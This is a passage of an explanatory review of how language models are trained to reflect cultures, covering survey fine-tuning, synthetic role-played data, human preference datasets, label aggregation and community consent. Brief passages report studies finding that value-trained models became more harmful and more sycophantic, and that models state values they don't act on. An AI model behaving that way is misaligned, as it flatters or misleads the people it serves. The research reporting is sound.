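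The training data may also be part of the problem, because each example contained only the group's most common answer, whereas the metric compares distributions. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37 per cent had answered 10 to the question about God, while Bielik answered 5 nine times out of ten. Training on only the most common answer can change a model's most frequent answer but can't teach it how much the group disagrees.

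The study tested only that one question, in one wording, and models' survey answers can change with the wording. It also can't show whether Bielik now writes or advises differently for Americans, because it tested nothing outside the survey.

### Saying and doing

Training models on survey answers assumes that what people tell an interviewer indicates how they behave. Li and colleagues support this assumption by citing a 1981 chapter by the psychologists Russell Fazio and Mark Zanna for the view that attitudes and behaviour are consistent. Adilazuarda and colleagues cite the same chapter for the view that there is a gap between them. The chapter partly supports both readings, because Fazio and Zanna argued that attitudes predict behaviour better when people have formed them through direct experience. If so, people's answers about their own parents would be better training data than their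 answers about migrants they have never met.

Accurate information about people's attitudes may still have little to do with the task. Training a model on how important God is to a Korean office worker doesn't teach it which online comments she would find hateful, or how she would turn down her supervisor's invitation. NormAd's stories are closer to these tasks because they describe behaviour in a situation, but they train a model to judge what somebody else did. The taarof examples trained Llama to produce the reply itself, which is a different skill, as the Indian stories showed.

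*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) examines advice-giving and describes a similar gap in models that state socially desirable values but don't follow them in their responses. Tenzer and colleagues warned of this mismatch, and training on surveys could leave it in place.

None of the three training studies had people from the cultures in question read what the models wrote. Li and colleagues came closest. They had GPT-4 write 65 open-ended questions on the survey's seven topics, and Gemini Pro rated the fine-tuned models' answers above GPT-3.5's in eight of nine cultures. They describe the fine-tuned answers as more direct, while GPT-3.5's set out several perspectives and called for respect. They did not ask Turkish or Bengali readers, for example, whether they preferred the direct answers, though this would have been inexpensive.

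### When trained values do change behaviour

Other research suggests that value training can affect a model's behaviour in harmful ways. In *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied models aligned with the values of individuals, as a personalised assistant might be. These models were more prone to harmful behaviour than models without fine-tuning. On standard safety tests, they were also slightly riskier than models fine-tuned on other data. The small difference suggests that much of the extra risk on those tests comes from fine-tuning of any kind.

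The values themselves also seem to contribute. Choi and colleagues found significant correlations between particular values and particular kinds of harm, and conclude that the models write in accordance with the values they were trained on. They propose reducing the risk with instructions in the prompt. The study concerns individuals, so its figures may not apply to national averages, but the mechanism could. The Arabic version of *CultureLLM* learned to agree strongly that men make better political leaders. If that answer influenced how it assessed a woman's job application, the training would have done harm while working as intended. Hershcovich and colleagues describe an unsolved conflict between respecting a community's values and protecting the people those values hurt. Developers face it in practice when they decide which survey questions to leave out.

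*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior* (2026) fine-tuned models on parts of existing preference datasets, each chosen to express one of 15 values. Training on positive values made the models safer. But training on one value also brought out related values and sometimes contrasting ones, so a developer can't expect to change one attitude in isolation. Training on any of the values also made the models use more human-like language and become more validating and sycophantic.

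The two findings on safety are compatible, since the effect probably depends on which values the model is trained on. A developer who picks values from a list can choose only positive ones, but training on a country's survey answers brings in whatever the respondents believed, including the answer about political leaders.

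## Training examples written by models

Hiring native speakers to write training examples is expensive. Putri, Haznitrama and colleagues spent more than $3,000 on about 3,000 multiple-choice questions in Indonesian and Sundanese for *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?* (2024). Choosing what to write about also costs money. *C-Mining* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that finding cultural topics in a million text entries would cost over $50,000 by hand, $1,750 with GPT-4o and $11.20 with its own automatic method. The estimate for manual work assumes five cents per entry, but the gap would remain wide even if that assumption were off by a fairly large amount.

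Many researchers have a model write the training examples, partly to cover places where they know no writers. *CulFiT* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) draws on material from more than 100 countries. This approach depends on the model already knowing the practices it writes about, and the four methods below mostly assume that it does.

### Role-played conversations

In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) trained models on staged conversations. Their method, CLCA, draws on research into how people acquire a culture by imitating others, receiving instruction and working out what others intend.

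1. GPT-4 adapts existing social scenes to China, Germany, Britain, Mexico or Japan, changing the names, jobs, settings and private goals. A London bar might become a teahouse in Suzhou. Further scenes come from two collections of social norms.
2. Two copies of Llama 3.1 70B play the speakers. Their instructions describe the culture in phrases such as "highly hierarchical".
3. GPT-4 rates each conversation for quality and cultural fit, then reviews its own ratings. The researchers discard conversations that it confidently rates as bad.
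4. A model states the intention behind each turn and any cultural expectation that explains it.
5. A smaller model trains on the conversations, from both speakers' sides, and on predicting the intentions.

Each of the 1,056 scenes was played twice, and the filter kept 509 of the resulting conversations. It kept about 37 per cent of the British conversations but only 17 per cent of the Japanese ones. Either Llama imitated Japanese speakers poorly or GPT-4 applied stricter criteria for what counts as Japanese.

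For the test, each trained model took on the demographic profiles of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents per country and answered 44 questions about social values. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer as the respondent. It also gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of the model's answers and that of the country's, which is 0 when the two are identical.

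| Training data for Llama 3.1 8B | Matching answers | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 0.601 |
| Conversations only | 34.5% | 0.570 |
| Intentions only | 31.2% | 0.604 |
| Conversations and intentions (CLCA) | 39.7% | 0.511 |
| CLCA without the filter | 36.1% | 0.564 |
| CLCA with Qwen2.5 32B as the generator | 34.9% | 0.562 |
| Conversations about mathematics | 32.6% | 0.582 |
| Role-played talk about local foods, festivals and so on | 31.5% | 0.613 |

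The last two rows are controls. Neither practice at conversation nor cultural facts improved the survey answers much, so something in the social exchanges probably mattered. Oddly, the intentions didn't help on their own, but adding them to the conversations raised the score by five points. Most of the other small models that Liu and colleagues tried showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

However, Llama 3.1 8B was the most favourable case. Of the six other models, five matched respondents' answers more often after training, by 0.2 to 4.3 points, while Qwen2.5 7B fell from 44.1 to 43.4 per cent. Qwen2.5 7B matched respondents more often before training than Llama did afterwards, so a developer who only wanted better survey answers would have gained more by switching from Llama to Qwen than by training Llama.

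The test also isn't fully independent of the training data. The role-players' instructions included each country's position on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which comes from the World Values Survey. Including these positions can't have been enough by itself to produce a gain, because the talk about foods and festivals came from the same pipeline and brought no gain.

### Critiques and a claim-by-claim reward

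Feng and colleagues designed their training data to address what a particular model gets wrong. They started from three collections of statements about cultures, mostly gathered from the web. A generating model combined related statements into a paragraph, then wrote a question about it and a reference answer. The model they wanted to train, called the target, answered the same question.

The generator then split both answers into single claims and compared them. For each reference claim, it noted whether the target had made the same claim, omitted it or contradicted it, and summarised these notes as a critique. It also translated the material into languages spoken in the relevant culture, then back into English to check that the meaning had not changed.

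In SFT, the target saw the question, its own answer and the critique, and learned to produce the reference answer. This stage used 25,344 examples in English and 20,140 in other languages. A second stage used DPO on 16,334 pairs, which a reward function selected:

$$S_p=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i,\qquad S_r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}r_j,\qquad S_{F1}=\frac{2\,S_p\,S_r}{S_p+S_r}$$

The target's answer contains m claims, and p_i is 1 if claim i matches something in the reference and 0 otherwise. The reference contains n claims, and r_j is 1 if the target's answer covers claim j and 0 otherwise. S_p is precision, S_r is recall, and S_F1 combines them. Only answers with S_F1 below 0.7 enter the DPO data, so that they differ clearly from the reference.

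In an invented example, the question is how to decline a Japanese supervisor's invitation. The reference has four claims: apologise, keep the reason vague, offer another time, and close with a stock phrase. The target's answer has three: apologise, keep the reason vague, and ask the supervisor to plan better. Precision is 2/3, recall is 1/2 and S_F1 is 0.57, so the answer qualifies for training.

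But each answer also has to name the cultural group, the topic and the language, and each of these counts as a claim. If the target gets all three right, precision becomes 5/6, recall 5/7 and S_F1 0.77. The pair then drops out of the training data, although the advice is as bad as before.

The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The BLEnD row averages the published scores for 16 countries and regions.

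| Test | Before | After | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalCultureQA (S_F1 × 100) | 64.5 | 72.9 | 72.8 |
| CANDLE500 (% correct) | 72.4 | 81.2 | 91.2 |
| CulturalBench (% correct) | 66.5 | 73.1 | 84.1 |
| BLEnD (% correct) | 44.6 | 48.0 | 62.2 |

The trained model matches GPT-4o only on GlobalCultureQA, which Feng and colleagues built with the same pipeline as the training data. CANDLE500 comes from one of the collections that supplied the training material. BLEnD, which people wrote by hand, is the fairest of the four benchmarks. The gains on it were modest, at 3.4 points for Llama and 3.2 for Qwen2.5 7B, but unusually consistent, since each model improved in 15 of the 16 places.

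The critiques account for about half of Llama's gain on GlobalCultureQA, since it scored only 68.6 without them. Training in English alone gave a score of 70.8.

A bigger problem is that the reward measures agreement with the reference, even when the reference is wrong. One published set of reference claims includes the claim that Afghanistan's football team qualified for the 2014 World Cup. The team has never qualified for a World Cup, so a correct answer would lose marks. Another question is how research supports the influence of kin selection on altruism in France. The untrained Llama scored 0.31 for an answer that explained the theory but added that little research dealt specifically with France. The trained model scored 0.89 for an answer that asserted that French findings support the theory but named none. This kind of training could teach a model to add a country's name to a general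 truth and state the result confidently.

### Learning from changed answers

*Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on its own outputs. The method, CultureSPA, assumes that a model has more cultural knowledge than it normally uses. This is consistent with the finding that worked examples in the prompt brought out taarof in Llama 3.

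The researchers gave Llama 3 8B 260 questions from the World Values Survey and had it write about 13,000 more in the same style. Llama answered each new question once with no country named and once as a person from each of 18 countries. The researchers kept a country's answer only if it differed from the answer with no country named. Suppose that Llama calls religion "rather important" by default and when answering as a Canadian, but "very important" when answering as a Nigerian. Only the Nigerian answer goes into the training set. This filtering left 62,127 examples, about 27 per cent of the total.

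The selection rule seems to help. In samples of equal size, training on changed answers improved the match with real respondents most, and training on random answers improved it less. Training on unchanged answers made the match worse for Asian and African countries.

The overall gain was small, though. On a scale from 0 to 100, the match with each country's most common survey answers rose from 66.2 to 67.3. The untrained model scored 67.5 when a longer prompt told it to consider which cultures were similar and which were different. Training on answers produced with that longer prompt raised the trained model's score to 68.0. The scale also weights questions unevenly, because it squares the raw differences between answers. The largest possible error on a ten-point question counts nine times as much as the largest on a four-point question.

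Xu and colleagues also compared one model trained on all 18 countries with 18 separate models. The columns show the share of the training data used.

| | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 66.2 | 65.8 | 66.2 | 66.4 | 66.8 |
| One joint model | 65.5 | 66.5 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 67.3 |

They suggest that the joint model learns how cultures relate to one another. It was also trained on 18 times as many examples as each separate model in the same column, but quantity can't be the whole explanation. With a fifth of the data, the joint model had about 12,400 examples, over three times as many as a separate model with all of its data, yet it scored lower. Perhaps a model needs enough examples for each country before the other countries' examples help. Differences of half a point are too small to support a firmer conclusion. The result agrees with Adilazuarda and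 colleagues' finding that one combined Llama adapter beat ten separate ones.

The method does not check whether a changed answer is true of the country. Starting from 13 survey questions instead of 260 gave almost the same score, which suggests that the model mainly learned to move further from its default when a prompt names a country. That would help where the model's assumptions about the country are roughly right, but exaggerate the error where they are wrong.

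Zeng and colleagues got mixed results when they repeated the method on Qwen2.5 7B with tests other than surveys. Scores rose by 1.6 points on BLEnD and on another cultural test, but fell by 0.7 on a third and from 34.8 to 30.2 on CulturalBench-Hard, a set of difficult true-or-false questions. *CultureLLM*'s survey-based training had nearly the opposite effect, raising the CulturalBench-Hard score by 4.2 points and lowering each of the others by two or three.

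### Rejection sampling

In rejection sampling, a model writes several responses and a judge discards the inadequate ones. *AlignCultura* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026) used two stages of rejection sampling to build a dataset called CulturaX, which is unrelated to the web collection of the same name.

The researchers sorted existing questions about culture into UNESCO's categories, such as crafts and festivals, and had Llama 3.1 8B write more for the sparse ones. After they removed near-duplicates, 1,769 questions remained. In the first stage, GPT-4.1 wrote up to three responses to each question, and Llama 3.1 8B accepted only those it judged helpful, harmless and honest. If no response passed, the question went to a second stage, in which Llama explained what was wrong, the researchers added this feedback to the question, and GPT-4.1 tried again, at most twice. They dropped the 269 questions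 that still had no acceptable response and kept 1,500.

The judge is the weak point because it is much smaller than GPT-4.1, the model it judges, and is unlikely to catch that model's mistakes about a little-known custom. It rejected 26 of the 27 questions on opera and 21 of the 23 on libraries, but only 4 of 391 in the main festival category. The high rejection rate for libraries is hard to explain. As a result of these uneven rejections, two overlapping festival categories supply just over half of the dataset, while opera and musical instruments have one example each.

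The three criteria may also favour caution. Kashyap and colleagues illustrate a culturally grounded response with the question of whether to serve alcohol at all family gatherings. Their preferred answer explains that practices vary and recommends respecting everyone's preferences. It is hard to object to, but a family in a particular town would not learn from it what its guests expect.

The reported gains don't come from training on this dataset. CultureLLM had a combined score of 48.1 and CulturePark, a related method based on simulated conversations, had 49.1, compared with 43.5 for Qwen3-8B. Both cultural methods date from 2024. The paper mentions a training split and training times but describes the comparison as zero-shot, so it is unclear whether any model was trained on the new examples.

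### Whether the generator knows the practice

Putri and colleagues tested this assumption in late 2023. They gave GPT-4 Turbo and 12 native speakers the same topics and asked them to write questions that people in Indonesia, or Sundanese speakers in West Java, would find easy. Reviewers found no errors in 69 per cent of a sample of GPT-4 Turbo's Indonesian questions and 51 per cent of its Sundanese ones. In nearly a third of the Sundanese questions, the answer options were in the wrong language.

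Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but overly general questions may be a more persistent weakness. On the topic of *kerupuk* (crackers), a native writer asked about *kerupuk rambak*, a particular kind, while GPT-4 Turbo asked what crackers are usually made of. That question is correct and relevant, but it would teach a model almost nothing about Indonesia.

GPT-4 Turbo also tended to repeat one answer when it lacked the relevant knowledge. When prompted to replace foreign concepts in English questions with Indonesian ones, it used the Komodo dragon far more often than any other replacement, once in place of a beaver. In an early trial in Sundanese, it replaced the bald eagle with a bird that doesn't exist.

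Recognising a practice is also easier than producing it unaided. GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered about 90 per cent of a sample of the native writers' Indonesian questions when it had a list of answers to choose from, but only 75 per cent without one. A model writing training examples has no such list, so multiple-choice scores overstate how well it would write them.

One remedy is to give the generator better source material. Zeng and colleagues looked for groups of related Wikipedia entries in which more than 80 per cent came from a single language, reasoning that such topics are specific to a culture. One such topic is the Chinese *jianghu*, a social and moral world outside official society. They used a large model to turn these entries into 50,000 training examples. Training on them raised Qwen3-32B's score on BLEnD from 82.6 to 85.8, whereas training on examples made the same way from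 randomly chosen entries lowered it to 81.1. The source material evidently matters, but encyclopedia entries describe a culture and don't show people acting within it.

### How a generator's defaults enter the data

A model tends to write what was most common in its own training data. *Agentic Large Language Models* warns that a student model trained on such text can exaggerate the biases of the model that wrote it.

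CLCA's published example shows how this could happen. In a Chinese shopping mall, a 35-year-old security guard directs a 45-year-old tourist to the toilets. The tourist thanks him, and the guard offers to escort him there. The annotating model attributes the offer to the respect customary in Chinese culture, especially towards an older person. The offer may just be filler generated by the role-playing model, but the student model learns it as a Chinese norm.

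Across the dataset, the model gave a cultural explanation for 53 per cent of the Mexican intentions, 45 per cent of the Chinese, 33 per cent of the Japanese and 30 per cent of the British. It may treat British behaviour as ordinary and Mexican behaviour as something to explain, although the low Japanese figure doesn't quite fit that pattern.

People may prefer a model's output even when it is exaggerated. *Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation* (2026) found that training image models on synthetic pictures made their output more faithful to a culture, but also more exaggerated. Native annotators still preferred these images to those from models trained on real pictures in 62 per cent of comparisons. Scaling down the change that training made to the model's weights reduced the exaggeration. Whether this works for text is an open question.

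### What native speakers can catch

None of the four methods used native speakers to remove bad training examples. Model judges are a poor substitute for assessing fluency and whether a text stays in character. *UPDESH* (2025), a project on 13 Indian languages, found that model judges agreed with people on 96 to 98 per cent of toxicity judgements but only 45 to 60 per cent of judgements of these two qualities.

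After GPT-4 had filtered the conversations, Liu and colleagues asked people from each country to check a small sample of those that passed. The share of intentions with a cultural explanation that these readers found plausible ranged from 61 per cent in Germany to 92 per cent in Japan, so a filter by native readers would have removed many more conversations. But the readers sometimes disagreed completely, with one calling a conversation excellent and another calling it impossible for the culture. One also pointed out that the judgement held only for a particular region. A filter that required unanimous approval might leave only the blandest examples.

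Native speakers can also help choose which model generates the examples, before any filtering. For *BhashaKritika* (2025), a collection of synthetic text in Indian languages, raters scored samples without knowing which model had written them, and the team used the scores to pick a model for each language. In *Polyglot Teachers* (2026), a native speaker among the researchers rated Tagalog examples from three models. Gemma 3 27B scored higher on cultural accuracy than the better-known GPT-4o mini.

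Filtering cannot add examples that the model did not write. Native readers would have struck out the imaginary bird, but they would have had no reason to reject the question about what crackers are made of. Somebody who knows *kerupuk rambak* has to write the question about it, or at least suggest the topic.

### Conversations in, survey answers out

CLCA reverses survey-based training by training a model on behaviour, in the form of role-played conversations, and then measuring its attitudes with survey questions. Its success with Llama is interesting because no survey question appeared in the training data. But it shows only that such conversations can change which survey answers a model picks. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the trained Llama would write a better refusal to a Japanese supervisor, which is closer to what the conversations were supposed to teach.

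The survey score may not reflect how good the conversations were. Llama's divergence from real respondents fell most for Germany, by 0.18, although German readers found the cultural explanations least plausible. For Japan, where readers found them most plausible, it fell by only 0.07. The readers' sample had only five conversations per country, so this could be chance, but it is still a reason not to choose training data by the survey score alone.

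## Training examples written and judged by people

Native speakers can write training examples, judge model responses, or do both. In *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025), they did both for 3,490 questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, most of which were about their own cultures. The resulting dataset, also called CARE, contains about 31,700 scored responses.

### From a question to a training pair

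One example in the annotation guidelines concerns how to address a boss in China. A question like this goes through five steps:

1. The researchers recruited two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators, most of them students or graduates with experience of living abroad. The guidelines called for native speakers who had lived in the culture for more than five years.
2. The annotators collected and rewrote questions. The one about the boss began as an English multiple-choice question. It became an open question with a reference answer: use the title and surname, as in "Manager Wang", or the title alone.
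3. Nine models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o, answered the question.
4. An annotator ranked the nine answers and scored each from 1 to 10.
5. The highest- and lowest-scored answers became the better and worse responses in a DPO pair.

In an invented pair for this question, "Call him Manager Wang" might have 9 points and "Use his first name, to seem friendly" 2 points. A model could learn the right form of address from this pair, but not much about how to write Manager Wang an email. Using only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers also discards the ones in between, which may differ more in the way a curt refusal differs from a good refusal.

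The scoring rules also favour facts. Annotators had to rely on the reference answer, give fewer than 6 points to any answer with wrong information, and otherwise reward useful detail. They needed the reference for some topics because native speakers aren't experts on everything. Without looking anything up, Japanese annotators knew the answers to only 17 per cent of the questions about things such as places and historical figures.

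Social norms were different, because annotators knew the answers to 87 to 100 per cent of the questions about them, while the best of the top ten Google results averaged less than 3 points out of 10. Paying people to write therefore probably adds the most new information on norms. The annotators wrote roughly 650 new questions, mostly on norms and everyday common sense, after searching social media for phrases such as "culture shock". This search favours customs that surprise people abroad and could miss those that nobody remarks on.

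### What training on CARE changed

Guo and colleagues trained four models on 1,513 Chinese, 644 Arabic and 757 Japanese questions, separately for each language. GPT-4o then scored the models' answers to 150 other questions per culture, on a scale from 1 to 10, by comparing them with reference answers.

| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.29 → 7.61 | 4.62 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.98 |
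| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.90 | 5.33 → 5.85 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.89 | 3.30 → 3.87 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.39 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Every score rose, which is encouraging for so little data. Guo and colleagues conclude that models that start with stronger cultural performance benefit more, but only Mistral fits that pattern. Llama started well behind Qwen and Gemma but gained the most in all three languages.

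It is less clear how much of the gain required cultural data. In Chinese, a translated general preference set of about the same size raised Llama only to 4.16 but raised Qwen to 7.55, almost as high as CARE did. In Arabic, a general set about three times the size of CARE worked just as well for Llama.

SFT on the human-written reference answers did much worse, lowering Qwen's Chinese score from 7.29 to 5.40. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that preferences are more useful than demonstrations. But SFT on a general instruction set lowered the score even further, to 5.09. Some reference answers are also only one sentence long, and the judge gives detailed answers higher scores, so SFT may mainly have taught Qwen to give short answers.

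For Japanese, more training on Japanese text raised Llama's score more than CARE did. The Swallow version of Llama, which had this training, scored 5.69, compared with 2.63 for the original, and CARE then raised it to 6.01. A developer whose model is weak in the target language should probably start by training it on native text.

### Free choice of topic in Aya and PRISM

CARE's annotators worked from a definition of culture. Aya, which supplied many of CARE's questions, collected questions and answers from native speakers of 65 languages without restricting them to culture, and one contributor asked how many hearts an octopus has. When Guo and colleagues filtered Aya by hand, they kept 27 per cent of the Chinese examples, 18 per cent of the Japanese and 3 per cent of the Arabic. Sahu and colleagues' looser tags gave a much higher share, 68 per cent, for the whole dataset. Aya also has no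 competing responses, so it suits SFT but not DPO.

For PRISM (Kirk et al., 2024), about 1,500 people held their own conversations with 21 models, mostly about values and controversial subjects, and rated the responses. The dataset keeps each person's judgements separate, so a developer can see who preferred what. But 99 per cent of the comparisons are in English, and only one person judged each prompt, so nobody can tell whether others would have disagreed.

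### Choices that nobody offers

People can only choose among the responses they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user struggling with a loss. One community might prefer a reply that draws on faith, and another a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, adding more judges will not reveal the first community's preference.

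Researchers, mostly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday prompts and chose among responses selected to express different values. The researchers also had 21 models answer the same prompts. In English, all the models leaned towards secular values and self-expression, but only 41 per cent of people's scores fell in that range. When a model wrote four independent responses, at least one expressed traditional values only 15 per cent of the time.

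Prompting one model to write four responses at once, representing "diverse values", raised the figure to 60 per cent. Zhang and colleagues then used PRISM's prompts to train two Llama models towards particular values. Models trained on PRISM's original responses beat the untrained ones only about half the time, no better than chance, while those trained on the varied responses won roughly 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. GPT-4o both labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so the experiment shows that varied responses make a preference learnable, but it does not show whether people preferred the trained models.

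Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts. Annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour and explained their choice in 44 per cent of comparisons. But prompting for variety can't produce a form the model hasn't learned, such as a local kind of condolence letter, so a person would still have to write at least one of the responses.

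### Datasets with less human judgement

*PLURAL* (2026) is larger still, with about 500,000 preference examples for 20 countries, but a model generated them from survey answers. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged that responses from models trained on these examples better represented their national values. That is better evidence than a survey score alone, though people only answered the surveys and judged the final responses.

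*Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2024) describes a preference dataset meant to reduce cultural harm. A model without safety training wrote loaded questions about 11 cultures, such as one asking how Arab xenophobia keeps Arabs from embracing new ideas. For the test questions, seven students per culture voted on whether each question was harmful, meaningful and in the right category. The researchers built the training questions by a similar procedure. The annotators had a narrower role than the paper suggests when it says the dataset incorporates feedback from diverse annotators.

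No person chose between the answers. In one kind of pair, a safe answer from a Llama model was marked better than a deliberately harmful one from Mistral. In the other, GPT-4 chose between two safe answers. The labels therefore reflect what Llama and GPT-4 treat as safe, and may not match what a Bengali or Korean reader would want.

Banerjee and colleagues trained three models with DPO and with ORPO, a method that combines SFT on the better response with a penalty on the worse one. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to single questions, which are either global (the same for every culture) or local (specific to each culture).

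| Model | Questions | Before | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4B | Global | 9.3 | 32.6 | 3.1 |
| Phi 4B | Local | 35.6 | 56.4 | 2.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Global | 17.7 | 14.7 | 3.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Local | 72.0 | 38.7 | 2.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | Global | 36.1 | 11.6 | 1.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | Local | 35.0 | 14.1 | 2.2 |

The paper's headline result for Mistral, a fall from 71.96 to 3.07 per cent, compares the local questions before training with the global questions after it. Compared like for like, the rate fell from 72.0 to 2.4 per cent on the local questions and from 17.7 to 3.1 per cent on the global ones. ORPO clearly worked on this test, while DPO made Phi considerably worse. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, both filtered the training answers and helped judge the results, which may make the trained models look better than they are. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed, and the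 models refused no more harmless requests than before.

### How a majority label erases a reading

Annotators in CARE agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 to 0.92. They worked from the same reference answer, and Guo and colleagues had excluded subjects likely to divide people, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are justified. A dataset about how to behave can't always avoid disagreement by leaving out such subjects.

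Suppose ten Japanese office workers compare two replies to the supervisor's dinner invitation. The seven who work at established firms prefer a long, apologetic refusal. The three who work at start-ups find it cold and prefer a short, friendly one. A developer could store these judgements in three ways.

A majority vote labels the long reply as the better response and discards the other three judgements. Training can always lower the DPO loss further by making the long reply more likely, and the data contains no sign that some readers dislike it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points to evidence that training on combined labels rewards a model equally for decisive choices whether or not annotators agreed.

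Keeping all ten labels preserves the split in the data, but DPO may still remove it from the model's behaviour. If the model can write only these two replies and starts with equal probabilities, the loss is lowest when

$$\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)=0.7$$

Here p is the probability of the long reply, and σ and β are as in the DPO loss. With β = 1, the best p is 0.7, the same as the share of judges who preferred the long reply. With β = 0.1, the value used for CARE, the best p is about 0.9998, and the short reply would appear about once in 4,800 replies. SFT on each judge's preferred reply would keep the 70 to 30 split.

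Even a model that faithfully reproduced the 70–30 split would often give the start-up employee the wrong reply, as with the unlabelled refusals to superiors and friends. The third option is to record who made each judgment, including the kind of workplace they work in. But then three people's judgments represent every start-up in Japan, and detailed records could identify those people.

Some disagreement between annotators is error, which combining labels reduces. Some decisions also need a single answer, such as a court ruling, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* acknowledges. But a developer who has the individual labels can always calculate a majority later, which is impossible in reverse. HelpSteer2, a general preference dataset, first came out with only the average of five annotators' scores, and its creators later released the individual scores. Written explanations like those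 in Community Alignment would also help distinguish a careless choice from a different reading.

Even when a dataset keeps every annotator's label, it leaves out the judgments of people who were never recruited. *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 finding that 75 per cent of annotators on Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform, were in the United States and 16 per cent in India.

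### Who controls the material

A community may not want its material in a dataset. Axios' *AI is ushering in a new era of colonialism* quotes Michael Sherbert, a member of the Algonquin of Pikwàkanagàn First Nation and a fellow at Queen's University in Canada, who says that some Indigenous knowledge is intentionally private. Other traditions are missing from training data because people pass them on by speech. Both look like gaps in coverage to a developer, but recording more speakers would only be a remedy for the oral traditions, and would be a violation where the knowledge is meant to stay private.

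Sherbert adds that consulting Indigenous communities takes time and money that companies racing their competitors are reluctant to spend. Brian Ritchie, a member of Chapleau Cree First Nation who founded an AI company, told Axios that he had seen no history of Indigenous people being involved in training AI.

At the Masakhane Research Foundation, local communities manage the research and development. *Aligning AI with Culture*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the foundation as a network of over 1,000 participants from 30 African countries that works on language technology for Africa. It stresses reproducible results and data sovereignty, meaning that the people who supply the data keep control of it. Participants can adapt open models such as Llama and DeepSeek to their own languages and values without paying for pretraining.

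This arrangement lets participants decide what to collect and what counts as a good answer, but gives them no say over the text that Meta or DeepSeek used for pretraining. Even with local control, people in a community can still disagree about who should govern a model and what it should contain. India's BharatGen project also promises data sovereignty, but the federal government launched it, and a national government may not represent a small community.

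Consent is also hard to withdraw after training, because nobody can simply remove one story from a model's weights. Adapters partly solve this problem. If a community's material went only into an adapter, the community could keep the adapter file, switch it off, or retrain it without the story. The training record would then need to state who gave permission, for which uses and until when.

Involving communities early also changes what a dataset contains. Bagheri Nezhad cites HESEIA and SAFARI, two resources made with communities, as evidence that designing a test with them affects which stereotypes, harms and everyday situations it includes.

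### What people want AI to leave out

A Google team surveyed 5,629 people in 13 countries between September 2024 and January 2025 for *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026). One question was whether any aspects of the respondent's culture should never be represented in generative AI tools.

| Country | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
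| Cameroon (56 people) | 43% | 34% | 23% |
| United Arab Emirates | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| Italy | 41% | 32% | 28% |
| India | 39% | 39% | 21% |
| Indonesia | 35% | 43% | 22% |
| Japan | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Nigeria | 34% | 45% | 22% |
| Germany | 33% | 37% | 30% |
| United States | 32% | 35% | 33% |
| France | 29% | 37% | 34% |
| Brazil | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| South Korea | 28% | 43% | 29% |
| Mexico | 23% | 41% | 36% |

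Respondents in every country mentioned religion and tradition, including prayers, sacred symbols and rituals. Those in Germany, South Korea and the United States also mentioned painful historical events, and some in Europe and Brazil named music and art. Across countries, people considered inaccurate output more harmful than no output.

Van Liemt and colleagues propose that a model never generate the most sacred material, and generate other religious material only when it can be highly accurate. They also suggest adjusting how readily a model refuses according to the user's region. The table gives reason for caution about regional adjustment, because no country had a majority who said yes. A regional setting would impose one group's limits on everybody else, much as a majority label does. For example, one Nigerian may think AI should never produce prayers, while another wants help with a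 prayer for a funeral.

The sample also leaves out Nigerian elders, who often look after traditions. Every Nigerian respondent was under 35, according to the paper's demographic table. One respondent in the United Arab Emirates, perhaps an Egyptian living there, wanted to protect the pyramids. The survey also asked whether a model that is unsure how to depict something should add a disclaimer, offer several versions or decline, but the paper doesn't report the answers.

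### Norms that harm some members

Hershcovich and colleagues left open how to handle norms that disadvantage some members of a community. But anyone who writes a preference pair about such a norm has to decide whether the preferred response should follow the norm, describe it or decline to help.

The case for following a community's norms is that adults are entitled to live by their own customs. A bride who wants to promise in her wedding speech to defer to her husband's parents has not asked for the developer's opinion. Refusing her would also be inconsistent, since developers are less likely to notice the unequal customs of their own society. Against this, a community's approval of a norm may come mainly from the people who benefit from it, and a model that helps enforce the norm in thousands of conversations adds to the social pressure behind it.

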